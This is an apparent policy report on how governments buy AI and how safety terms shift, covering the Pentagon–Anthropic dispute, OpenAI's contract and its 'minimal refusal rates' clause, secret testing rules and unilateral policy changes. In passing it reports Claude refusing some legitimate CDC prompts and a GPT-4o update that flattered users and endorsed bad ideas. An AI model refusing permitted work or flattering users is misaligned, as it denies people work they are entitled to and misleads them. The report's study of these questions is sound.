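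Neither Will nor Wilkinson mentions a duty to report incidents, to warn agencies before a model changes or to help them move to another supplier. Agencies might still get such terms from GSA's general rules on buying AI or from their own orders, even if the announcements omit them. But a buyer usually has the most leverage just before it commits, and the announcements suggest that GSA used its leverage mainly to negotiate price.

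When the introductory deals ended, the developers asked for more money, but there is no report that they asked for weaker obligations. Dependence that only raises the price is the milder form, because the public loses money but keeps whatever protection it had. However, the deals may have contained few obligations that the developers wanted to drop.

### Rivals, open models and falling prices

The case against worrying about civilian dependence is fairly strong, since agencies can leave at any time and three large developers want their business. At least until the end of February, Google's $0.47 offer also limits what the others can charge for ordinary office work, because an agency that finds ChatGPT too expensive can move its staff to Gemini.

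Prices are also falling quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the price of a fixed level of benchmark performance falls about 13-fold each year. If the agency with 10,000 staff did the same work at the same quality a year later, its $1.2 million bill could fall to about $92,000. A developer that tried to exploit a dependent agency would be doing so while market prices were falling.

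But agencies' bills are unlikely to fall that fast. Agencies tend to want the newest models, and staff use more tokens once they start giving whole tasks to agents. To benefit from falling prices, an agency may also have to switch to a cheaper model, which brings back the costs of retesting and retraining. The new deals also fix a percentage discount, so unless a contract freezes the list price too, the developer can raise what the agency pays even at 50% off.

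Having agreements with several suppliers also doesn't guarantee that an agency treats them as equivalent. The Department of Health and Human Services, for example, gave Anthropic a sole-source award, meaning one made without competing bids, though it may have had a good reason. The Pentagon had agreements with four developers when it found that it relied on one.

Open-weight models can reduce a government's dependence on a developer further. Their developers publish the trained model, so a government can run a copy on its own computers, and nobody else can withdraw that copy or suddenly change it. The government has to pay for the hardware and the people to run it, and may have to accept a less capable model. It also takes over responsibility for safety, because a developer can't monitor a model that runs on someone else's machines or easily enforce a usage policy there. The developer's lack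 of control is an advantage for an agency that worries about losing access, but it also removes the developer's restrictions for anyone who relied on them.

### What happened with Fujitsu and Horizon

Britain's Post Office shows how bad dependence on an IT supplier can get. From 1999, Fujitsu ran Horizon, the accounting system for the Post Office's branches. Faults in Horizon made it look as though money was missing, and courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters, who run local branches, in cases that relied on its data. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause such shortfalls.

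Even so, the Post Office couldn't leave Fujitsu, and its branches were still using Horizon more than five years after the High Court's ruling. It tried to move Horizon from Fujitsu's data centres to Amazon's cloud and gave up in 2022. Its project to build a replacement ran late and over budget, so it kept extending Fujitsu's contract. In January 2024, with public anger at its height, Fujitsu promised not to bid for new government work until the public inquiry had ended. The promise excepted existing customers and cases where the government agreed that it needed Fujitsu's skills.

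The Pentagon removed Claude in seven months over a contract dispute, while the Post Office could not remove Horizon in five years after one of the worst miscarriages of justice in British history. Some of the difference comes from competence, money and the minister-level order behind the Pentagon's removal, but the products also differ greatly. Horizon was built for one customer. It held the accounts of more than 11,000 branches and connected to the banks and government services they dealt with, and no other company sold a ready-made equivalent. Claude takes in text and produces text, as its competitors do, and the records it worked on stayed in other systems.

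In that respect Horizon is much closer to Maven than to Claude. An AI model could still resemble Horizon if an agency let a developer build the whole service, including the records and the software that staff use every day. A benefits agency that bought such a service would be choosing a supplier for a decade or more, even if the contract ran for only two years.

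## Who reopened the safety terms of the Pentagon's AI contracts?

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By autumn it was asking the company to drop every restriction on how the military could use Claude. The most detailed account of what followed is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin decided one of Anthropic's two lawsuits over the dispute.

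Anthropic's limits weren't new. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The government gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, with those two limits in force. Lin found no sign that the Pentagon regarded the limits as a security risk at the time.

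The limits were weaker than they sound because they depended on the military keeping its promise to follow them. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude or block a prohibited use. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. If an officer had used Claude to compile files on thousands of Americans, the company might have learned about it from news reports.

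### From a request to an ultimatum

In talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff, the department wanted a new provision letting it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Officials also wrote "any lawful use" and "all lawful purposes", apparently meaning the same thing. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons.

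The phrase "all lawful purposes" changes who decides whether a use is allowed. Anthropic's policy listed prohibited uses, while the new wording permits any use that is legal, and the department's own lawyers will usually be the first to judge what is legal.

The difference matters most for surveillance. Suppose an agency lawfully holds separate records of where people's phones have been and what they post online. A team of analysts might take years to combine them for a whole city, but a model could do it in days. That might be legal, because lawmakers didn't expect anyone to be able to do it.

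Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks for the Pentagon, that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans". The two exchanged arguments and draft contract language from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026, and the emails later became public through the lawsuit. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons for a different reason. He thought Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for them, though a better model could one day change that. Michael asked Anthropic to trust the department and its principle of lawful use.

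Amodei also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Lin describes the private talks as respectful throughout, but the public statements were less so. In his January memo, Hegseth promised to replace "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". The same month, Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies.

On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and stop Pentagon partners and other agencies from working with the company. Alternatively, Hegseth might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply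 Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to use and essential to the Pentagon.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed the formal designation on 3 March.

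On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, in the four-page memo justifying the designation, he had called Anthropic a hostile party and an unacceptable threat to national security. It's hard to see why he would have wanted to sign a contract with Anthropic if he believed that. The email makes more sense if the designation was partly meant to pressure Anthropic during the talks.

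### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and the company had to challenge the designations in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| | California case | Washington, D.C. case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on the Pentagon's national security systems | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 act on supply chain security |
| Court | Federal district court | Federal appeals court (D.C. Circuit) |
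| Interim decision | 26 March: suspended the measures | 8 April: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Also decided | Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors were unlawful | Neither ban was at issue |

Much of the California case depended on § 3252, which defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system, tamper with what it does or otherwise undermine it. Lin read this as covering secret acts such as hacking, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly. The government first warned that the company might switch Claude off or alter it during an operation, but undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic can't access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might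 secretly corrupt a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to install it.

The Pentagon had also skipped some of its own safeguards. The law requires the secretary to consider less intrusive measures, but Lin found only boilerplate statements that none were available. The department's rules call for its under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract and so had a stake in the result.

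Lin also ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. Anthropic lost its separate claim that Trump's order exceeded the president's powers.

The D.C. Circuit was much more deferential. When the judges refused to suspend the designation in April, during the war with Iran, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in how the military obtains AI, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao held that Hegseth had acted within his authority and that the designation was reasonable. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

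The disagreement comes partly from differences between the two laws. Lin relied heavily on the word "adversary", but the 2018 act isn't limited to adversaries. In its rehearing request, Anthropic complained that the majority's interpretation gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

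The courts also disagreed about why the government had acted. The April order attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The September majority rejected the retaliation claim. Lin, however, concluded that the public criticism was a substantial motive, and that the government hadn't shown it would have done the same over the refusal alone.

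If the D.C. Circuit is right, other developers can be designated simply for holding to a safety restriction. If Lin is right, the penalty was for telling the public, and a developer that refused quietly might have lost only the contract. Lin's reading would be better for safety conditions but worse for transparency.

The majority's main practical worry was that "overly constrained AI models", a phrase Reuters quoted from Katsas's opinion, might shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail. Anthropic can't switch off an installed model, but a model can refuse a task because of how its developer trained it. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix the problem. The worry therefore has some basis, but it applies to every developer's models, and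 the government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

Both cases may continue. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case before it. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. Weinger (2026) reported in August in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* that the government was expected to appeal the California ruling.

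For now, the two rulings leave Anthropic roughly where MeriTalk described it after the interim decisions in the spring. Anthropic can't supply the Pentagon, and contractors can't use Claude in their Pentagon work, but Anthropic can supply other agencies and contractors can use Claude in other work.

Even a complete victory for Anthropic in court wouldn't bring back the limits on surveillance and weapons. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier, and her interim order in March expressly didn't require it to use Claude. The lawsuits can protect Anthropic's business, but Claude's usage policy doesn't restrict how the military uses other models.

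### OpenAI's agreement and the May contracts

OpenAI announced a new agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The agreement allowed use for "all lawful purposes", the term Anthropic had refused. OpenAI said it would rely instead on filters and monitoring that it controlled.

OpenAI's arrangement is almost the reverse of Anthropic's. Anthropic had a firm contractual limit but no technical means of enforcing it, while OpenAI accepted a much broader contract and said it kept the technical means to enforce limits. Amodei told his staff in a memo that OpenAI's "safety layer" was "safety theater". He had just lost the customer to OpenAI, so his opinion warrants some skepticism. But outsiders can't easily check OpenAI's account either, because the contract language that would settle it isn't public.

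The Pentagon's choice also fits poorly with its stated fear of Anthropic. It had warned that a supplier might interfere with a model during an operation, then signed with one that said it had full discretion over the filters around its model. The unpublished terms may limit that discretion, or the department may have objected more to a company's stated right to refuse than to its technical ability to do so.

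Within days, OpenAI and the Pentagon added the language against domestic surveillance. OpenAI probably requested it, since the public anger was directed mostly at the company. It also had to consider its own staff, some of whom joined Google employees, all acting in their personal capacities, in filing a court brief supporting Anthropic. OpenAI was in a good position to ask because the Pentagon was at war, had just banned the only frontier model on its classified networks, and had reason to avoid a dispute with a second developer. OpenAI may not have needed to threaten to leave, and there is no evidence that it did.

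The Pentagon wasn't giving up much, either. Its spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If the new wording bans only illegal surveillance, the phrase "all lawful purposes" already excluded it. Tillipman's doubts about how much the amendment prohibits therefore matter. The amendment would be a real restriction if it stopped the department from combining records it lawfully holds. Even a clause that repeats the law has some value, because OpenAI could object to a breach of contract without first having to prove that the Pentagon had broken the law.

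By the time the Pentagon made agreements with other suppliers in May, Hegseth's memo had made "any lawful use" the standard wording. Suppliers that had never worked with the military therefore had no stricter terms to renegotiate. Their agreements would not appear in a count of renegotiations, even though the limits that Anthropic had kept for two years were no longer the starting point. Each new supplier that accepts the standard wording also makes it easier for the Pentagon to do without one that refuses.

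The table sets out who asked for each change and what happened to the safety condition.

| Change | Who asked | Leverage | Effect on the safety condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic offers to drop most of its restrictions, from autumn 2025 | Pentagon | Access to GenAI.mil and future business | Would have been weaker, but the talks failed |
| Pentagon demands an end to the last two limits, early 2026 | Pentagon | Threats to Anthropic's other business | Unchanged on paper, then irrelevant once Claude was removed |
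| OpenAI's new agreement, February | Pentagon set the "all lawful purposes" standard | A large customer that Anthropic had just lost | Weaker contractual limits than Anthropic's, with filters OpenAI says it controls |
| OpenAI's amendment, March | Probably OpenAI | Public anger and the Pentagon's need for a replacement | Somewhat stronger, at least in wording |
| Agreements with other suppliers, May | Pentagon set the standard in January | Several suppliers to choose from | No stricter term to reopen for a supplier new to military work |

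Only the March amendment is clearly a renegotiation in the strict sense, because both sides changed an agreement they had already signed. It's also the only change in the table that strengthened a safety condition. The weaker terms came from new contracts and a change of supplier, so someone who looked only at amendments to signed agreements would miss them and conclude that safety conditions at the Pentagon had improved in 2026.

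### Was Anthropic's veto a form of hold-up?

In the Pentagon's view, Anthropic was the one exploiting dependence, since the military had come to rely on Claude. An unelected supplier in that position has some power over military decisions if it can refuse a lawful use. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that "operational control" belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". The only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit came from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. The institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a vendor who can withhold, alter or put conditions on critical technology creates an operational risk even without any intent to sabotage.

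The best evidence for this view is a meeting on 4 December 2025, where Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. If dozens of drones were approaching a ship and the crew couldn't approve each shot quickly enough, the captain might want to let the model choose the targets. If that counted as lethal autonomous warfare, someone would have to call Anthropic first. Anthropic probably meant the offer of exceptions to make its limits more flexible, but it understandably alarmed the department.

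Still, hold-up means demanding better terms after the other side has invested, and Anthropic didn't ask for better terms. It wanted to keep two limits that had been in place from the beginning and was willing to drop most of the others. It also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another provider, which is close to the opposite of exploiting a switching cost.

That offer had limited value because no rival was ready on the classified networks. The Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic gave the company's refusal more weight than it would have had in an ordinary software contract. But the Pentagon could have insisted on "all lawful purposes" in July 2025, when it was signing with four developers at once. Instead, it worked for months under limits it later described as intolerable.

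The Pentagon's remaining argument is about who should decide, and it's a serious one. Elected governments are accountable for how they fight in a way that companies aren't. But someone could fully accept that and still think a government should respond to a supplier's conditions by buying from someone else.

### Was the government being opportunistic?

The Pentagon's request for different terms wasn't opportunistic in itself, since Hegseth's memo applied to all AI suppliers and a customer's needs can change. If the Pentagon had cancelled its agreement and moved to OpenAI, this would have been a fairly ordinary contract dispute.

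Anthropic was willing to leave, but the government's penalties made leaving very expensive. The July agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be 20 times the most it could earn from the agreement in a year. The estimate comes from a company suing over the loss, so it may be high, but it would have to be many times too high for losing the contract to be the larger loss.

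Lin makes a similar distinction when she calls the measures "an exercise of sovereign power, not contractual power". An ordinary customer can stop buying, but it can't tell a tank manufacturer to stop using Claude for its payroll, as Hegseth's order did on its face. The government later conceded that no law authorised that part of the order.

The narrower exclusion from the Pentagon's own systems is easier to defend. Cancelling Anthropic's agreement wouldn't have removed Claude from products that other contractors sell to the military, and the department argued in court that it needed the designation to reach them. Lin replied that Michael never mentioned this reason in his memo and that ordinary purchasing rules already deal with risky subcontractors. The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the 2018 act, so it may well be lawful, but Hegseth could still have used it to gain an advantage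 in the negotiation.

The Pentagon seems to have been entitled to want the limits gone and to stop buying Claude. The wider measures seem opportunistic, because the ban on other agencies and the order to contractors are hard to explain as protection against a risk in military software.

The measures failed to make Anthropic accept the term. The company may have valued the two limits more than the revenue, or expected the courts to block most of the damage, which Lin did within a month. Staff and other customers might also have lost trust in the company if it had given in.

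The measures may have had more effect on other companies than on Anthropic. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. Anthropic made the same point about American companies in general when it requested a rehearing, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A developer that has watched this may decide not to propose a safety condition, and nobody would be able to count how often that happens.

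### How this compares with government-led renegotiation of concessions

The dispute partly resembles those in Limeira and Tucumán, where local governments pressured water companies over tariffs that previous administrations had agreed to. It is even more like Italy's decree on Autostrade, because the Italian state also used a power that no ordinary party to a contract has. In each case the government had accepted terms that it later found inconvenient, and the company had to decide whether to comply, sue or leave.

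The usual explanations for government-led renegotiation don't fit this case very well, though. In the Latin American data, most such renegotiations followed elections, but the Trump administration signed the July 2025 agreement itself and asked for changes within months. There was no currency crisis or recession to prompt the request, and neither side seems to have been arguing about price.

The obsolescing bargain doesn't fit this case either, because Anthropic had little invested in the Pentagon that it couldn't use elsewhere. The government therefore had to threaten something outside the contract that Anthropic would care about losing.

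Investors in concessions charge more when they distrust the government. An AI developer could also raise its price to the Pentagon, but signing whatever standard terms the department offers is easier. The people the safety conditions would have protected then bear the risk, and the contract price doesn't reflect it.

The largest difference is whom the safety condition restrains. In a concession, a safety duty binds the operator, and the state is supposed to enforce it for the public. If the operator wants the duty relaxed, the state can at least refuse. Anthropic's limits restricted the state, and the only party able to insist on them was a private supplier that couldn't see whether the state was complying. The Pentagon itself asked to remove these limits on its conduct, so Guasch's advice that governments should refuse renegotiation more often doesn't help here.

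## Can the public tell what was agreed and when it changes?

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon left an unusually full public record, because the company sued and its emails with officials ended up in court files. The public has nothing comparable for OpenAI, Google and xAI, which signed prototype agreements at the same time. In July 2025 CDAO announced the companies' names, the $200 million ceilings and a plan to develop "agentic AI workflows". Parts of the contracts became public more than a year later, and only through a lawsuit.

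The lawsuit relied on the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records and sue if an agency doesn't release them. Agencies can still withhold material under exemptions such as those for national security and trade secrets. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes how the news site, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, obtained more than 400 pages covering the four July 2025 agreements and later amendments. Many of the pages are heavily redacted.

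An ordinary federal contract would have left more of a public record. The government lists most of its spending on a public website, USASpending.gov. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* explains that "other transaction" agreements are exempt from this listing because they fall outside the main purchasing rules. The public could find them in another federal database, but the Trump administration began phasing out anonymous access to it. In late February 2026, the database's main site started redirecting visitors to a system that requires a government login.

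These databases show a contract's parties, dates and amounts, but not its clauses. Full access would therefore show that a contract exists and has been modified, but not its safety conditions. For example, Poulson found a $3.5 million OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command that had gone almost unnoticed. It was active on 2 March, when OpenAI told the public that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use its services. The contract doesn't contradict that statement, because Cyber Command isn't the NSA. But the same officer has led both organisations, and people reading the statement would probably have wanted to know about the contract.

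The headline amounts can also be misleading. When Poulson wrote, the Pentagon had committed about $2 million under OpenAI's prototype agreement, or 1% of the announced $200 million.

### What the released pages contain

The released text is most informative about cooperation. All four companies agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, and the Pentagon could in return brief them on missions, threats and its plans for adopting AI. The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest. She is right, but the developers also know the most about their unreleased models. The forecasts would be more useful if someone independent could check them.

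The pages are much less informative about safety. As the projects grew, the Pentagon added items to the list of what it was buying, and the government blacked out their descriptions on grounds of military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026 allowed use on classified networks, and the government redacted the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section.

That section might settle who controls the filters around OpenAI's model. None of the released documents for Google or xAI has an oversight section. This doesn't show that those companies agreed to less oversight, because The Intercept was still waiting for their classified-network agreements.

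The same amendment provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands. In its public statement, OpenAI presents this as a safeguard, with security-cleared safety researchers also "in the loop". An engineer on site is more likely to notice a prohibited use than one in San Francisco. But it is unclear what the engineer could do about it, and the engineer is also there to help the military use the model.

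OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* claims that the agreement has more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's. The company lists three red lines, against using its AI for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons and for high-stakes automated decisions, and says the signed agreement contains them. It may contain them, but outsiders would need to see the wording to tell how much they prohibit.

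### The clause about "minimal refusal rates"

One of the released documents, numbered P00003, is an expanded version of OpenAI's prototype agreement. Among other things, OpenAI would have to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models". The document defines these as models designed for national security uses that "have minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*.

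A refusal is a model's reply that it won't do what the user asked. For example, the consumer version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise targets for drone strikes. Khlaaf takes "minimal refusal" to mean a model with few or no safeguards. More mildly, it could mean a model that doesn't refuse legitimate requests, such as an analyst's request to translate a bomb-making manual found in a raid. The clause could support either reading because it sets no numerical limit on refusals and doesn't list any requests the model should still refuse.

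Under either reading, the clause is relevant to the protection OpenAI offered the public. A model's refusals are one of the technical safeguards the company said it would rely on, and a contractual duty to minimise them would weaken that safeguard. OpenAI said it was unwilling to remove "key technical safeguards" to improve performance on national security work.

The government gave several accounts of whether P00003 was the real contract:

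| Who | What they told The Intercept |
|---|---|
| Justice Department lawyer for the Pentagon | It was the signed and executed version |
| The same lawyer, hours later | Disregard that, because the Pentagon needed time to investigate |
| Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon special assistant | It may have been a draft, but he wasn't sure what it was |
| The same lawyer, days later | It was not the final version, and the correct one would follow at no definite date |
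| Jacob Bliss, a Pentagon spokesman | The phrase isn't in any active contract with OpenAI |

OpenAI says that P00003 was an early draft from the Pentagon, that OpenAI rejected the wording, and that the Pentagon agreed to remove it.

Some evidence weighs against these denials. The Intercept asked the Pentagon for executed contracts and told it to leave out drafts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. A separate page, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003 that day. However, a draft and a final version could easily have the same number, so the signatures may belong to a final version that the government hasn't released.

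The two denials also differ in scope. Bliss spoke only of active contracts. His statement would be true even if the clause had been in force from 6 February until a later amendment replaced it. OpenAI's statement rules that out, because the company says it never agreed to the wording at all. It had an obvious reason to deny the clause, but a false denial would be risky when the government has promised to produce the correct document in a lawsuit. On balance the document was probably a draft. (The Intercept has a separate copyright case against OpenAI, which it discloses in its reporting.)

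The amendment of 27 February has the same heading about mission models, but the government blacked out everything under it. OpenAI and the Pentagon may have deleted the phrase, softened it or replaced it with something more precise, such as a list of tasks the model must perform.

It's fairly clear that the Pentagon asked for a model that rarely refuses, since OpenAI said so in its denial, but outsiders can't tell what the two sides agreed to. The clause in force is still not public. It took a lawsuit to make public a clause that both sides say is not in force, and the government's lawyer then gave conflicting answers about which version was the contract.

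### Amendments are hard to follow even for Congress

OpenAI and the Pentagon changed their agreement again within days, after the public backlash over surveillance. Axios reported on 3 March that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had approached the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering about it, which suggests that the company asked for the change. The two sides had agreed on the new language but had not formally signed it. The public learned of the change from unnamed sources and OpenAI, whose accounts can't replace the signed text.

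Four months later, Senator Elizabeth Warren, who sits on the committee that oversees the Pentagon, was still trying to find out what the agreement contained. In a letter to Hegseth on 6 July, Warren (2026) asked whether OpenAI's terms on 1 May were the same as on 28 February. She also requested the full text of the Pentagon's agreements with eight companies, announced on 1 May, and asked whether their terms were identical.

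According to Warren, the Pentagon had told Congress only that these contracts allowed the technology to be used on classified systems for all "lawful operational use". One of the eight companies, Reflection, had not yet publicly released a model. Warren is a critic of the administration and her letter argues a case, but she asks basic questions about what the government had signed.

She also asked whether the Pentagon had offered any of the eight companies narrower language than it offered Anthropic. If it had, that would undermine its position that Anthropic's limits were intolerable in principle, while offering everyone the same terms would count in its favour. Secrecy therefore prevents outsiders from confirming or disproving the government's account.

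### A seven-page framework that nobody may read

The rules for testing models before release are even harder to see. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order classified the process of benchmarking the models' cyber capabilities. It didn't require the White House to publish the framework, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that only participating companies would get the details. The day before, an official had said the framework was complete, without saying what was in it or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

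Some of the framework's contents leaked. People briefed at the White House told Axios that it covers only closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. During the review, a developer's employees would have limited access to the model, and detailed logs would record who used it.

The participating companies may not have much more information than the public. They commented on a draft, but Axios reported in September that they were "essentially relying on memory" for the framework itself. This makes later changes very hard to prove. Suppose officials tell a developer next spring that the framework has always required a particular test. If the developer remembers it differently, it would have no text to cite, and the public wouldn't know there was a disagreement.

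On 1 September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for disclosure of the framework, the names of those involved and the legal authority behind it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's argument that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release their products, and which customers get early access, without oversight from Congress or the public. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that critics similarly worry the government may be deciding who gets a head start.

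The two sides reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories of records. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal in November. The government did have to list what it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list:

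| Withheld record | Pages | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 cybersecurity law, internal deliberations |
| Draft executive order, 24 May, which the government cites on legal authority | 7 | Internal deliberations |
| 28 messages telling AI developers which "trusted partners" may use a model before release | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, confidential business information |

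The case for secrecy is strongest for the messages to developers. The government says it derived the list of trusted partners from developers' confidential customer lists, and a hostile state might want to know which companies hold an unreleased model.

The case for withholding the whole framework looks weaker. The government says that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that it can't release any part separately. If officials classified the document, that may explain why the companies had to rely on memory. But it's hard to see how an enemy would benefit from learning that the framework excludes open models. The exemption for internal deliberations is also a poor fit for a finished document that officials had gone through with companies, although it can protect a president's communications too. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these grounds by early November.

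Published test results could have made up for some of this. But administration officials also told CAISI, the government's model-testing centre, to pause public reports on its reviews while the executive order took effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

### Changes that need no renegotiation

Someone with every contract could still miss important changes, because developers can alter much of what governs an AI service by themselves. Similarly, a gym whose contract binds members to "the house rules" can close an hour earlier by putting up a new notice, without changing anyone's contract.

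A developer can revise its usage policy, the principles behind that policy, or its safety framework (its own rules on what tests and safeguards a model needs). It can also replace the model behind a service. The new version applies unless a government contract fixes a particular one.

On 4 February 2025, Google announced a change to its AI principles, which until then had ruled out AI for certain kinds of surveillance and for technologies whose main purpose is to injure people. In the announcement, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika cited a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead it. They wanted companies and governments to work together on AI that supports national security. The principles governed what Google itself would build and sell, so they weren't strictly a usage policy, but they limited military work in much the same way.

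Five months later, Google accepted its Pentagon award. The old principles might have been an awkward subject in those negotiations, but Google had changed them by July. The timing doesn't show that the Pentagon asked for the change. The Intercept notes that OpenAI had dropped its own ban on "military and warfare" uses the year before, so competition between the companies could explain the change just as well.

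OpenAI revised its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, on 15 April 2025. The new version allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would already have changed the level of risk in the world. The conditions include checking beforehand that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and acknowledging the change publicly.

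The reasoning has some merit, since a safeguard at one company does less good if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. But it makes one developer's safety condition depend on how its least careful competitor behaves. An agency that chose OpenAI partly for its framework could end up with weaker protection because of a decision at a company it has never dealt with.

The same revision removed persuasion from the risks the framework tracks. OpenAI said it would instead deal with political manipulation through its usage rules and its guidance on model behaviour. Someone who followed only the framework would see a protection disappear and have to read the other documents to judge how much of it had moved there.

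Replacing a model can be the least visible change. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The company began withdrawing it three days later. It explained that it had given more weight in training to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some of its expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but the other tests looked good. OpenAI also said it hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

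Users noticed this change quickly because the flattery was obvious. A benefits office might not notice if its model became slightly more inclined to agree with caseworkers' suggestions. The office's contract, the usage policy and the product's name would not have changed.

The Pentagon's classified networks are better protected against model changes made without renegotiation, because the department controls when a new version is installed. A civilian agency that uses a model through the developer's own service is more exposed. But freezing the model at signing would be a poor solution, since later versions also fix security holes and make fewer mistakes. OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering model, for example, was a good change made without renegotiation.

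### How well do developers keep voluntary commitments?

Promises that a developer can revise on its own may still be worth something if developers mostly keep them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues, scored 16 companies on the eight commitments they made to the Biden administration, starting in 2023. The average score was a little over half, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%.

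The companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights, the files that contain a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 got zero.

These scores depend on what companies had disclosed. A company with excellent security would get zero if it never described it, and there are good reasons not to publish the details. The 17% is therefore closer to a measure of how much of the promise an outsider could verify, which for most of the companies was nothing, than to an estimate of how well they protected their models. The study also covers only one point in time, so it can't show whether companies keep their commitments less well once a government depends on them.

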